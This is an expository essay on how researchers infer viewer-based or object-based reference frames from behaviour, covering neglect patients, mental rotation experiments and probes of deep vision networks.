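# Inferring how deep vision networks represent objects from behavioural tests

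## Reference frames and the inference from behaviour to format

Any description of where something is depends on a reference frame, which consists of an origin, axes and a scale. In vision, a viewer-based frame takes its origin and axes from the viewer's eyes, head or body or, in an artificial network, from the pixel grid of the image. An object-based frame takes them from an object in the scene, so the object's parts keep their coordinates when it moves or turns. Since the 1970s, psychologists and computer scientists have disagreed about which kind of frame human vision uses to recognise objects and to direct attention. They have argued mostly from behaviour, such as how long people take to name a rotated picture or which half of a drawing a patient ignores after brain damage. Researchers now run similar tests on deep vision networks, which are many-layered artificial neural networks that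 learn to process images. In both cases, they try to infer from responses how the system organises information about the object internally.

The names for these frames vary. "Egocentric" usually means viewer-based, and many papers use "allocentric" and "object-centred" interchangeably for object-based. But *Reference frames in visual selection*, a review of the neuropsychological evidence, distinguishes allocentric from object-centred codes and argues that at least the allocentric kind is psychologically real. Two papers that report "allocentric" coding may therefore be reporting different findings.

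### One mug, two sets of coordinates

A picture shows a mug in profile, with its handle on the right and a red dot on the handle. In the viewer's coordinates, the mug's centre is at (4, 2) and the dot is at (7, 2). If the mug rotates 90 degrees anticlockwise about its centre in the picture plane, the dot moves to (4, 5), directly above the centre. An object-based description should stay the same, because the mug itself has not changed.

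Getting that description takes three steps. First subtract the object's centre: (4, 5) minus (4, 2) is (0, 3). Then undo the object's rotation, which here means turning the result 90 degrees clockwise, from (0, 3) to (3, 0). Finally divide by the object's size, which is 1 in this example. The dot lies at (3, 0), three units to the mug's right, where "right" means the side that is on the viewer's right when the mug stands upright. In general, for a part at position x on an object with centre c, anticlockwise rotation θ and size s, the object-based position u is

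u = R(−θ)(x − c) / s

where R(−θ) stands for a clockwise turn through θ. The centre, rotation and size together make up the object's pose. (In three dimensions a rotation takes three angles to specify instead of one, but the recipe is the same.)

| Mug's rotation | Dot in the viewer's frame | Where the viewer sees it | Dot in the mug's frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (7, 2) | right of centre | (3, 0) |
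| 90° anticlockwise | (4, 5) | above centre | (3, 0) |
| 180° | (1, 2) | left of centre | (3, 0) |

### Content and format

The conversion can also be reversed: x = c + s R(θ) u. So a system that stores the mug's pose and the object-based positions of its parts has the same information as one that stores the pose and the viewer-based positions. The two systems differ in format, which is how a system lays out its information.

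Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, illustrated the difference with the number thirty-seven, which is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Every format makes some information explicit and leaves other information harder to extract. For the mug, object-based positions make it possible to check whether it is the one from yesterday by comparing two lists directly. Viewer-based positions require a change of coordinates before that check, but they make reaching for the handle simpler, because the arm starts from the viewer's body.

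Content and format are both separate from use. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that an internal state can carry information in a format that later stages cannot exploit, and that even information in a convenient format may have no effect on what the system does. Their standard example is the retina, whose output contains enough information to identify an object, although the brain needs much more processing to extract the identity. They add that usability is always relative to the decoder. With a complicated enough decoder, one could claim that the retina already represents cats and chairs.

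A representation is invariant if it stays the same when the object's pose changes, and equivariant if it changes in a regular way, so that one can recover the pose from it. The dot's position in the mug's frame is invariant. The viewer-based positions of the mug's parts are equivariant, because when the mug turns by 90 degrees, the whole set of positions turns by 90 degrees about its centre. Invariance does not show that a system uses an object-based frame. A system that produces only the label "mug" for every pose is invariant, but it may have no coordinates for the handle in any frame.

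### Stored views and structural descriptions

Theories differ on how people recognise an object when its pose changes. In view-based theories, people match viewer-based features to stored views of the object. In other theories, they use a structural description, which lists the object's parts and their relations to one another.

Marr and Nishihara (1977), in *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes*, compare viewer-based and object-based frames. Viewer-based descriptions are easy to derive from an image, but they change with the vantage point, so a recogniser has to treat different views of an object more or less as different objects and store many of them. This is fine for some purposes. For example, a squirrel that only needs to tell trees from other things can rely on features of a vertical trunk that look much the same from anywhere on the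 ground. Telling a left hand from a right hand is much harder, because a viewer-based system would need a separate case for every appearance a hand can have. An object-based system ideally needs only one stored description per object, but it must find the object's axes in the image before it can describe the object.

Marr and Nishihara thought object-based coordinates were worth this drawback. In their theory, the visual system finds a shape's natural axes, mainly from its elongation, and describes the shape as an arrangement of sticks along those axes. The description is a hierarchy: one stick for a whole human figure, then sticks for the torso, head and limbs, then sticks for the segments of an arm. The "object-based frame" is therefore a set of nested frames, one for the whole object and one for each part that has parts of its own. If a whole horse had only a single frame, the description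 of a leg's shape would change whenever the leg swung relative to the torso, and object-based coordinates are meant to remove that kind of instability. The theory also keeps viewer-based coordinates, and includes a mechanism that holds an axis's position in both frames at once and converts between them.

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed another kind of structural description. Its parts come from a set of 36 simple volumes called geons, such as bricks, cylinders and cones. The visual system identifies them from properties of edges that survive most changes of viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved and whether two edges are parallel. The relations between parts distinguish objects made of the same geons. For example, a cylinder with an arc on its side is a cup, but with the arc on top it is a pail. Biederman notes that none of this requires an object-based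 three-dimensional model, because features of the flat image are enough to identify each geon. The proposed relations also include whether one part is above, below or to the side of another, so turning a cup by 90 degrees can change its handle's position from "side" to "above". The scheme therefore has explicit parts and relations but is not object-based throughout.

Biederman's own experiments provide much more evidence about the parts than about the reference frame. In one, volunteers had a tenth of a second to view each line drawing, which had 65 per cent of its contour missing, before naming the object. Their error rate was 54 per cent when the gaps fell at corners and junctions, and 31 per cent when they fell in the middle of lines. That fits a stage that works out parts from their edges and needs the corners to do it, but it leaves open how the system then records where the parts are.

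Whether a system makes parts explicit is therefore a separate question from which reference frame it uses, and it may use more than one. In *Structure constancy*, Green (2015) considers the experience of seeing an object keep its structure as its geometry changes. Green argues that this experience requires a format that makes part structure explicit, and that it plausibly draws on several reference frames at once.

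### The inference, step by step

Most behavioural work on reference frames, with people or with networks, has the same skeleton:

1. Find two frames that normally coincide. For an upright mug, the viewer's right and the mug's right are the same side.
2. Pull them apart by moving or turning the object. At 180 degrees the dot is on the viewer's left and still on the mug's right.
3. See which frame performance follows. Suppose someone does badly with things on the left. If they now miss the dot, their errors follow the viewer's frame. If they still report it and miss whatever is on the mug's left, their errors follow the mug's.
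4. Conclude that the system encodes objects in the frame that performance followed.

A result like the one in step 3 is a behavioural dissociation, in which performance varies with one variable but not with another, though the two variables normally vary together. The person in the example is usually a patient with unilateral neglect, a failure after brain damage to attend to one side, usually the left. Some of these patients appear to neglect the left side of objects as well as the left side of space.

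The first three steps are matters of experimental design, and a careful experimenter can get them right. Step 4 is harder because formats are not observed directly. The performance an experimenter observes depends on the format, the processes that operate on it, and the readout, which is the stage that turns an internal representation into a response. Inferring the format from performance therefore requires assumptions about the processes and the readout.

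Sometimes the assumption is reasonable. Marr thought that psychophysics, which measures how perception varies with the stimulus, could help determine the nature of a representation, and he gave an example from Kent Stevens's work. When people judge how a surface tilts in space, their errors are about the same size over a wide range of orientations. Stevens inferred that the visual system stores the angles themselves rather than, for example, their cosines. This inference is good if the noise in the stored quantity is constant, whatever that quantity is. If the noise varied to compensate, storing cosines could produce the same errors.

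It is easier to find two explanations for one result when the result concerns reference frames. Pierre Jolicoeur found that people take longer to name an object the further it is from upright, and concluded that they rotate it mentally before recognising it. Biederman accepted the reaction times but attributed them to a mismatch between descriptions, because turning the object disturbs the "top-of" relations between its parts. The naming times alone don't show which explanation is right.

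Performance can also depend on viewpoint when the format is fully object-based. Marr and Nishihara pointed out that a horse's main axis is easy to find from the side but hard to find when the horse faces the viewer, because the torso then points along the line of sight. A water bucket seen from directly above poses the same problem. A system built to their design would be slower or less accurate with such views, so an experimenter who followed step 4 mechanically would misclassify it as viewer-based.

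### What "object based" can mean

The opposite error, treating an object-based effect as if it were an object-based representation, has caused more trouble. An object-based effect is observed behaviour that depends on an object's extent, shape or movement and not only on its place relative to the viewer. An object-based representation is a hypothesis about what goes on inside the system, and the effect is at best evidence for it. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "object-based".

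The inference is also harder because people use "object based" for mechanisms that differ greatly in strength. The cognitive scientist Michael Mozer, whose simulations reproduced object-based neglect with a viewer-based map, distinguished four senses of the phrase. The weakest is grouping in such a map, and the strongest is a full structural description. One way to gauge the difference between them is to ask how much of the change of coordinates a system carries out.

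A system that only groups keeps a viewer-based map and marks which locations belong to the same object. Attention to a mug's rim then spreads to the handle and stops where the table begins. Attention therefore follows the mug's outline, even though every location in the map has viewer-based coordinates.

Suppose instead that the system subtracts the mug's centre and stops there. It now has a frame that travels with the mug but keeps the viewer's axes, and it puts the dot on the turned mug at (0, 3), above centre. Slide the mug across the table and the description stays the same; turn it and the description changes. If the system undoes the rotation and the size as well, the dot goes to (3, 0), and the frame is object-based in the full sense. Even so, a set of coordinates is only a set of places. For a structural description the system must also divide the mug into a cylinder and an arc and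 record how they join. (These possibilities don't form a strict ladder. Biederman's scheme has the parts and the joins without the whole change of coordinates.)

Many tests shift an object from one side of the display to the other and check whether performance follows the object's left or the viewer's left. These tests can't distinguish a reference frame that only moves with the object from one that also rotates with it, because the object never rotates. Rotating the object can distinguish them, but only if nothing else in the system compensates for the rotation before the response.

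### Looking inside a network

Experimenters can inspect every internal quantity in a network, whereas with a human subject they have only the responses and, at best, a partial measurement of brain activity. This difference is a large part of the reason to ask the old question again.

Most deep vision networks are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the grid of numbers it receives and computes how strongly each filter responds at each position. Later layers combine these responses over larger and larger regions, and in a classification network the last layer gives each category a score. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch and its position in the grid into a list of numbers. It then mixes information between patches, near or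 distant, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. In both designs, the numbers a layer computes for an image are called its activations, and researchers usually mean these when they refer to a network's internal representation.

Both designs start with a pixel grid, which is a viewer-based frame. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, hold that convolutional networks without feedback connections never really leave this frame, because their representations stay tied to the input and include no concept of an object. They argue that human vision begins with a grouping stage tied to the retina, then moves a few selected objects into a frame of their own, where they persist even when hidden from view. This contrast may well be right for the networks they reviewed. But the form of the input doesn't fix the format of every later layer,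 and training could in principle produce layers that carry out some or all of the change of coordinates, so the format has to be tested.

Researchers usually use a probe, a decoder trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the image, such as the viewpoint. Most probes are linear. They only take weighted sums of the activations, so a successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form. Baker and colleagues cite one claim that can be tested this way, that a convolutional network trained only to categorise objects represents their pose in its middle layers, where a linear decoder can recover it, though not from the input or the output. They also say that decoding can't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. Showing that requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether later processing or the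 output changes as predicted. If a network relies on the mug's orientation, altering the activations that encode the orientation should make the network respond as though someone had turned the mug.

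## Experiments on patients with unilateral neglect

Unilateral neglect most often follows damage to the lower part of the right parietal lobe, usually from a stroke. Patients leave the food on the left of the plate, skip words on the left of a page, or copy a drawing without its left half. Healthy people notice things about equally well on both sides, so their performance doesn't show where the visual system divides left from right. Neglect reveals this division, so an experimenter who works out what the neglected things are to the left *of* seems to have found the visual system's reference frame. *What is 'left' when all is said and done?* (Behrmann and Geng, 2002) poses the problem this way, and this reasoning made neglect look like an unusually clean test of reference frames.

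The distinction between neglect relative to the viewer and neglect relative to the object is less clear than it looks, partly because the viewer alone has several frames of reference, including the retina, head and trunk. In one experiment that Behrmann and Geng describe, patients moved their eyes to lights 5, 10 or 15 degrees to either side of where they were looking. With the eyes straight ahead, performance was best on the right and got steadily worse towards the left. When the patients looked 15 degrees to the right, with head and trunk still facing forward, targets to the left of their gaze were still harder, but the neglect was much milder. So both the target's position on the retina and the position of the eyes in the head mattered. Other studies found that turning a patient's trunk to the left also reduces neglect. Most experiments on objects keep the eyes, head, trunk and screen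 lined up. They can compare the object's left with the left shared by all of these, but they can't show which of the viewer's frames matters.

The other complication is that neglect has no sharp boundary. Zebhauser, Vernet and colleagues (2019), in *Visuospatial Neglect*, contrast it with hemianopia, which is blindness in one half of the visual field. Hemianopia stops at the midline, whereas neglect worsens gradually towards the neglected side. A patient who neglects the left may therefore do worse with the left-hand of two objects even when both are on the right. Much of the argument over the experiments below depends on this gradient.

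### Tilted shapes and shifted rows

Driver and Halligan (1991) showed one patient pairs of tall, meaningless shapes and asked whether the two were the same. When they differed, the difference was on one side of the shape's long axis. The left of an upright shape is also on the viewer's left, so Driver and Halligan tilted the shapes by 45 degrees, which can put a feature on the left of the axis to the right of the viewer's midline. The patient still missed differences on the shape's left.

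This separates the side of the shape from the side of the viewer's midline, but the shape's left can still be further left for the viewer than the shape's right. Suppose a bump is near the top of the shape at (−1, 4), measured from the centre, so that its mirror-image position is (1, 4). Turning the shape 45 degrees clockwise moves the bump to about (2.1, 3.5) and the mirror position to about (3.5, 2.1). Both are now well to the right of the midline, but the bump is still 1.4 units to the left of its counterpart. Two mirror positions that start 2 units apart horizontally are 2 cos θ apart after a tilt of θ, which stays positive until the tilt reaches 90 degrees. A patient whose attention weakens from right to left would therefore do worse on the shape's left at any smaller tilt, even without an object-based frame. Driver himself later accepted an explanation of this kind, and Pouget and Sejnowski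 built models on the same idea.

Arguin and Bub (1993) asked a patient to name a letter in a horizontal row of four items, where the other three were filled circles. The row's position on the screen varied, from having its rightmost item at the point where the patient was looking to having its leftmost item there. The patient named the letter more slowly the further left it was in the row, and the row's position on the screen did not affect this slowing. The design separates position in the row from position relative to the eye, but the experiment never rotated the row, so a letter at the left end always had all its competitors to its right. A gradient that works on relative position would therefore also explain the result. There is also some doubt about whether the row counts as an object, since four separate items form a group at best.

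Walker and Findlay's patient R.R. looked only at the right side of individual objects, but could scan both sides of a scene and could move the eyes leftward when an object's left half appeared in the left visual field. This rules out a simple inability to look left, but does not show whether R.R. neglected the object's own left side or just the left-hand part of whatever R.R. had selected.

Driver and colleagues (1994) changed the frame without moving the critical feature. An equilateral triangle has three axes of symmetry, and people can see it as pointing along any of them. In a row of similar triangles, the direction of the row usually determines which one they see. Take a triangle balanced on one corner with a small gap in its top edge. The gap is on the left of the perceived axis if the triangle seems to point up and to the right, and on the right if it seems to point up and to the left.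 Patients were worse at detecting the gap when the neighbouring triangles put it on the left of this axis. This is better evidence than a tilt gives, because the gap stays in the same position relative to the eye, the head and the page. But the positions of the neighbours do change, so competition for attention between nearby items might still explain the result.

Pavlovskaya and colleagues (1997) placed cues beside geometric shapes. Information to the left of a shape's centre of mass was harder to detect than information to its right, which suggests that the visual system finds each shape's centre and divides the shape there. Finding a centre is only the subtraction step in converting to object-based coordinates. Each shape's left side was also further left for the viewer, so the experiment can't show whether the visual system undoes an object's rotation. Behrmann and Geng acknowledge that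 all four of these designs, from the tilted shapes to the cues, share this limitation.

### The rotating barbell

To rule out the gradient as the explanation, an experimenter has to turn the object until its left end is further right than its right end. Behrmann and Tipper did this in 1994 with five patients. They showed a "barbell", two coloured circles joined by a horizontal bar, and asked patients to press a key when a white spot appeared inside one of the circles. The barbell stayed still on some trials, and on others it turned slowly through 180 degrees before the spot appeared, so that its ends swapped places while the patient watched.

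| Where the spot appears | What the barbell did | Which end of the barbell | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's left | Stayed still | Left | Baseline |
| Viewer's left | Turned 180° | Right | Better than baseline |
| Viewer's right | Stayed still | Right | Baseline |
| Viewer's right | Turned 180° | Left | Worse than baseline |

If neglect depended only on place, the rotation should have made no difference, because the final displays were the same apart from the swapped colours. Four of the five patients showed the pattern in their reaction times. The fifth made too many errors for a reaction-time analysis but showed it in accuracy.

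The patients might have treated the circles as two objects, each keeping its own share of attention as it moved. Tipper and Behrmann (1996), in *Object-Centered Not Scene-Based Visual Neglect*, tested this by removing the bar between the circles. Seven patients, three of them from the earlier study, did 480 trials each. The display stood still for one second and then turned for 1.7 seconds, and a spot appeared on two-thirds of trials. Older adults without brain damage, 13 tested with the barbell and 8 with the separate circles, detected spots equally fast on both sides in every condition.

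With the bar in place, the patients showed the same speeding on the left and slowing on the right. Without the bar the effect disappeared, and there was a slight trend in the opposite direction on the left. The key test, the three-way interaction between display, rotation and side, was just significant at p < .05 (F(1, 6) = 6.02), which is moderate evidence with seven patients. Three of them did the barbell trials a year before the trials with separate circles, so recovery or practice during that year could have contributed to the difference. The other four did both versions within a week or two.

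In some patients, neglect moved completely to the other side. In Patients 4, 5 and 6, rotation narrowed the gap between the sides, but responses on the viewer's left remained slower. Patient 6 showed almost no object-based effect. Tipper and Behrmann conclude that attention uses a viewer-based and an object-based frame at the same time, in proportions that vary between people. They note that the three patients with the weaker effect had milder neglect.

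The patients might have simply followed the good end of the barbell with their eyes. Someone who starts by looking at the right-hand circle and keeps looking at it as it moves will be looking left when the spot appears. Tipper and Behrmann retested two of the patients with a digit that flashed at the centre of the screen on a sixth of the trials, for 200 milliseconds for one patient and 150 for the other. That is too short for an eye movement to the centre, so a patient could read the digit only if they were already looking there. Out of 80 digits, one patient missed 11 and the other failed to report 7 correctly. The barbell effect persisted, which makes eye movements an unlikely explanation. But people can also follow an object with attention while their eyes stay still, and Mozer's simulations reproduce the result in roughly that way. Behrmann and Geng object that patients with right parietal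 damage are bad at this because they have trouble directing attention leftward, with or without eye movements.

The barbell has no top, front or left of its own. One end counts as the left because it was on the viewer's left when the barbell appeared. The experiment therefore separates where a part is now from where it was a few seconds ago. An object-based frame would keep track of each end's original side, but so would a tag attached to each end of a connected shape. Removing the bar shows that the connection matters, which is good evidence that the visual system groups the circles into one object, but it doesn't show that the visual system gives that object a set of coordinates.

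A third version, in *Attention accesses multiple reference frames* (Behrmann and Tipper, 1999), added two squares that stayed still while the barbell turned. The spot could appear in a square or in one of the barbell's circles. Patients did worse when it appeared in the square on the viewer's left and, in the same display, when it appeared in the circle that had started on the left. This rules out the idea that they had pictured the whole scene from another angle, because the squares would then have changed sides too. Neglect in each reference frame was also stronger when spots appeared more often in that frame. Damage to a fixed map should not produce this pattern, so the way patients allocated attention must be part of the explanation.

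### When the effect fails to appear

Farah and colleagues (1990) had already looked for object-based neglect with familiar objects and found none. Their patients read letters scattered over drawings that were upright or turned onto one side. When a drawing lies on its side, the object's left is at the top or bottom from the patient's view, so neglect of the object's left should cause a difference between top and bottom, but there was no such difference. Patients neglected their own left and the left of the surrounding room. In one way, this is a fairer test of an object-based frame than the barbell, because a familiar object has a known top and front, and its left doesn't depend on what happened a moment earlier.

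Behrmann and Moscovitch (1994) repeated the test with coloured outlines and asked patients to name the colours. They found no object-based neglect for drawings of objects or symmetrical letters either. For asymmetrical letters, however, patients neglected the colours on the letter's own left, even when the letter lay on its side. This is probably because left and right help identify such letters, since a mirrored "b" becomes a "d" while a mirrored "A" is unchanged. If so, the visual system works out an object's left and right only when the task or the object's identity requires it. Human vision would then not use the same reference frame for all objects.

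Buxbaum and colleagues (1996) tried the barbell test on another patient. They got the object-based result only when they told the patient to rotate the barbell mentally.

### Neglect of a mentally rotated image

Buxbaum and colleagues proposed that mental rotation also explains other researchers' results. A patient who sees the turned barbell may mentally turn it back to its original position and then neglect the left side of the resulting image. The patient would then miss spots on the end that began on the left, even though that end is now on the right of the screen. In this account, the damage affects only a viewer-based representation, and the object-based pattern comes from the mental rotation.

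Neglect also affects mental images, which supports this account. Zebhauser and colleagues describe a famous demonstration by Bisiach and Luzzatti, who asked patients from Milan to describe the Piazza del Duomo from memory. When patients imagined standing at one side of the square, they described what would be on their right. When they imagined standing at the opposite side, they again described what was on their right, which now included the things they had just left out. The patients still had memories of the whole square but could only access the half that was on their right from where they imagined standing.

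Behrmann and Geng reject mental rotation as an explanation of the barbell results. Behrmann and Tipper never told their patients to rotate anything, and people have no reason to do something so slow and effortful to detect a spot. Mental rotation also depends heavily on the right parietal lobe, which is damaged in most of these patients. These are decent arguments, but the second is weaker than it seems, because damage can impair an ability without abolishing it, and Buxbaum's patient was evidently able to follow the instruction to rotate.

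The two accounts are also closer than the dispute suggests. Mentally turning an object back is the rotation step of converting to object-based coordinates, so both sides believe that something compensates for the rotation. They disagree on whether this happens automatically or only on request, and on whether the result ends up in a map that otherwise holds viewer-based positions. A pattern of missed targets can't settle the second question. The effect of instructions does bear on the first, and one patient needed the instruction while most of the dozen or so barbell patients didn't.

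Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, extends the reinterpretation to every kind of evidence for object-based or world-based frames, including recordings from single neurons in monkeys. One argument, a conceptual one, is that a window to the left of a house's door from outside is to the right of it from inside. Since the house hasn't changed, "left of the door" must have referred to a viewer all along. Filimon thinks that people who seem to use an object's frame are actually lining the object up with themselves, imagining themselves somewhere else, applying a learned rule or recognising a familiar view. On this account, a patient with neglect mentally turns the object upright, or has a gradient of attention that makes the left of everything less salient, or both. Filimon also cites findings that neglect of objects' left sides becomes milder the further the objects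 are towards the patient's good side, whereas a purely object-based deficit should not depend on where the object is.

The house example shows that somebody has to decide which side to call left, but not that they must decide again at every viewing. In the earlier example, the mug's coordinates got their "right" from a viewer facing an upright mug, and then stayed fixed to the mug. Filimon's definition is also very broad, since it counts a frame as egocentric if it refers to the observer's present, remembered *or imagined* position. It is hard to think of a pattern of neglect that could count against a view defined this way, because a patient may always have imagined the object the other way up. The narrower claim, that a viewer-based gradient and some mental realignment can explain most of the neglect results, is testable and looks strong for everything except the barbell and the cases of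 word neglect described below.

### One drawing, two kinds of neglect

Karnath and Niemeier had three patients search for a target among letters. When all the letters were one colour, the patients neglected the left half of the array. When the letters formed vertical bands of different colours and the patients had to search one band, they neglected the left part of that band, including areas they had searched well when the letters were all one colour. If the pattern of neglect revealed the format of a damaged representation, it should not have changed between tasks while the damage stayed the same.

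Leyland, Godwin and colleagues (2017), in *Neglect Patients Exhibit Egocentric or Allocentric Neglect for the Same Stimulus*, point out that the colours, the size of the search area and the instructions about where to attend changed together in that study. They instead kept the picture constant, using an outline drawing of the heads and shoulders of a man and a woman side by side. Patients either traced over the picture or copied it onto paper while a tracker recorded their eye movements. Nobody told them where to look. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistics, they tested six patients with neglect, five stroke patients without it and nine healthy older adults.

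All the patients had shown ordinary viewer-based neglect on standard tests. When tracing, they left out much of the left-hand figure and spent less time looking at that half of the picture. When copying, they left out the left side of *each* figure. They now looked more at the right side of the left-hand face, which they had neglected while tracing, than at the left side of the right-hand face, even though the latter was further towards their unaffected side. The interaction between task and region was clear for the neglect patients (F(3, 15) = 8.24, p = .002) and absent in both control groups.

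Leyland and colleagues explain this by how people do the two tasks. Tracing is one continuous movement over the whole picture, whereas a person copying finishes one figure, or one part of it, before going on to the next. On their account, patients attend to the whole picture when tracing and so neglect the left-hand figure, but attend to one figure at a time when copying and so neglect the left side of each. The sample is small, but the lesions and the picture were the same throughout, so the difference between patterns has to come from the task. Behrmann and Plaut likewise found that what patients leave out when copying depends on several frames of reference and on how the figure divides into parts.

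Both figures in Leyland's picture were upright, so the left of each figure was also the left of the attended region from the viewer's perspective. Either a viewer-based map with an adjustable window of attention or a system that switches between two reference frames would produce both patterns. The result does show that researchers can't, as is common, give a patient one test, label the neglect "egocentric" or "allocentric", and assume that the label describes the representation the stroke destroyed.

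### Do the two kinds of neglect come apart?

Another way to argue for two frames is to find patients who have only one kind of neglect, ideally with the two kinds following damage to different parts of the brain. This takes larger groups and a quick test. A popular one uses a page of outlined apples, some complete and others with a gap on the left or the right, and the patient has to cross out the complete ones. Failing to cross out complete apples on the left of the page counts as egocentric neglect. Crossing out an apple with a gap on its left side counts as allocentric neglect, because the patient evidently didn't see the gap.

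Medina and colleagues (2009) tested 171 people within 48 hours of a right-hemisphere stroke. Egocentric neglect was associated with damage or poor blood flow in areas including the supramarginal gyrus of the parietal lobe, while allocentric neglect was associated with areas further back and lower down, including the posterior inferior temporal gyrus. Chechlacz, Rotshtein and Humphreys (2012), in *Neuroanatomical Dissections of Unilateral Visual Neglect Symptoms*, found a similar division in a meta-analysis of the published lesion studies. Egocentric symptoms were associated with damage around the supramarginal and superior temporal gyri and in structures below the cortex, and allocentric symptoms with damage further back, in the angular, middle temporal and middle occipital gyri. Both types of symptom were associated with damage to the long fibre tracts that connect these regions.

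Other groups found no such separation. In studies by Yue and colleagues and by Rorden and colleagues, both reviewed by Filimon, some patients had egocentric neglect alone, but none had allocentric neglect alone. Rorden and colleagues scored both kinds on a continuous scale instead of sorting patients into categories. The two scores rose together, and the lesions overlapped heavily. They suspect that some of the dissociation in earlier studies came from the scoring, which could place a patient with both problems in the "allocentric" group. The kinds of neglect a patient has may depend only on how much of the middle cerebral artery's territory the stroke has affected. Milder strokes would damage the centre of that territory and produce egocentric neglect, and larger ones would extend further back and add allocentric neglect.

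Zebhauser and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to different test batteries, which is plausible given how inconsistent the testing is. Williams, Kernot and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial Neglect Subtypes, Definitions and Assessment Tools*, reviewed 371 articles and counted 292 tools for detecting neglect. Two-thirds of the studies used at least one tool without specifying which kind of neglect it measured. The studies used 16 labels for egocentric neglect and 18 for allocentric neglect, and their definitions of allocentric neglect fell into three groups. The reviewers conclude that many of the tools can't distinguish the subtypes.

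Even a perfectly clean dissociation would leave the question of format open. The apples are all upright, so each apple's own left side is also on the viewer's left. The test separates noticing items across a page from noticing details within an item. These could be different processes in different places that both use viewer-based coordinates, and a lesion map can't rule that out unless the test includes upside-down apples.

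### Words, faces and opposite neglect

The results that are hardest to explain with a viewer-based account come from reading. Caramazza and Hillis (1990) studied N.G., whose left-brain damage caused neglect of the right side. N.G. made errors on the last letters of words, as expected for ordinary print, where those letters are on the right. But N.G. also made errors on the last letters when words were printed vertically, when mirror writing put those letters on the viewer's left, and when spelling words backward from memory.

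No gradient across the visual field can explain N.G.'s errors. In mirror writing, the neglected letters are on the side that the gradient favours, and the spelling task has no visual stimulus. N.G. also can't have tracked the end of the word from one side to the other, because nothing moves. Mental rotation doesn't fully explain the errors either, because rotating a mirror-reversed word within the page never makes it normal. N.G. would have to flip the word over, or recode it letter by letter into the usual order. N.G.'s deficit must therefore affect an internal representation in which the letters' positions depend only on the word.

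N.G.'s errors are among the best evidence for an object-based frame in neglect research, but words are unusual objects. Their letters have a fixed order, which literate people store and use for both spelling and reading. N.G.'s errors may arise in this stored spelling, which runs from first letter to last and need not have any visual axes. The errors are therefore much weaker evidence that vision describes objects such as mugs and faces in their own coordinates.

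Results from a patient studied by Young and colleagues (1990) narrow the gap a little. The stimuli were faces made from the halves of two different people, and the patient was poor at identifying the left half, even when the face was upside down and that half was on the viewer's right. Unlike a barbell, a face has its own top and bottom, and unlike a word, it has no spelling to learn. Attention carried along by a moving object can't explain the result, because the face stayed still. Mentally turning the face upright can explain it, and people might well try to do this to recognise a face.

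Humphreys and Riddoch (1994, 1995) reported a different problem for simple viewer-based accounts. Their patient J.R. left out whole words on the *right* when reading a page, but missed letters on the *left* when reading individual words. A single gradient of attention can favour only one side, so it can't produce both errors. J.R. must have had at least two representations with opposite biases, one for the layout of separate objects and one for the layout of parts within an object. This is stronger evidence for two levels than any of the group studies provide, because both errors occurred in the same person with the same kind of material.

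Even so, both levels could be viewer-based. A map of the page could be biased towards the viewer's left, and a map of the selected word towards the viewer's right. Testing whether the word map turns with the word requires upside-down words, whose first letters are on the viewer's right.

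## Experiments on recognising objects from new viewpoints

The other main evidence about reference frames comes from people with healthy brains, who learn an object in one pose and then have to recognise it in another. They may become slower or less accurate as the object turns away from the views they know, and the extra time or errors are called the viewpoint cost. If there is a viewpoint cost, experimenters usually infer that memory holds viewer-based representations. If there is none, they infer object-based ones.

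### Mental rotation

The best-known example of a viewpoint change impairing performance comes from a task that needs no long-term memory. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two arms had the same shape but differed in orientation by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. In the other half, one arm was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

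For matching pairs, people took about one second when the arms had the same orientation. Their times rose linearly with the difference in orientation, reaching between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. They got only 3.2 per cent of trials wrong, and all eight said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. Shepard and Metzler put the speed of this "mental rotation" at roughly 60 degrees per second.

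People took no longer to mentally turn an object in depth than in the picture plane. A turn in the picture plane only rotates the drawing, whereas a turn in depth changes its outline and angles, so a process that worked on the flat drawing should have taken longer for turns in depth. People therefore seem to have used a three-dimensional description. But a three-dimensional description can still take its axes from the viewer, so this result doesn't settle which reference frame they used.

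Having to tell objects from their mirror images also makes the task unlike ordinary recognition. In *When Does Human Object Recognition Use a Viewer-Centered Reference Frame?* (1990), Tarr and Pinker explain why someone with object-based representations might still need mental rotation for this. If an object's own axes can be either left-handed or right-handed, the object and its mirror image get the same description. To tell them apart, a person would have to mentally turn the object upright and compare its sides with the left and right of their own body. People might therefore need rotation to tell left from right, but not to recognise the object.

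### One dimension or two

Tarr and Pinker removed the need to tell left from right by using three stick-like shapes, none of which was the mirror image of another. Nine people studied the shapes only upright and learned their names. The shapes arranged similar line segments in different ways, so no single feature was enough to identify one. Each had a clearly marked base and vertical axis. When people then named the shapes at other orientations, each degree of tilt added 2.42 milliseconds to their response time. This corresponds to a rotation rate of about 410 degrees per second, much faster than for the cube arms but within the range of earlier mental-rotation experiments.

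People might still have been watching for mirror images out of habit. In another experiment, 13 people learned to give a shape and its mirror image the same name, which made left and right irrelevant by design. The cost remained. It nearly vanished, however, for shapes that people could identify from one side alone:

| Shapes | What identifies them | Added time per degree of tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetrical | Parts on both sides | 2.42 ms |
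| Asymmetrical, with mirror images given the same name | Parts on both sides | 3.65 ms |
| Symmetrical | Either side alone | 0.63 ms |
| Symmetrical but skewed | Either side alone | 0.29 ms |
| Two unlike sides, each unique to its shape | Either side alone | 0.18 ms |

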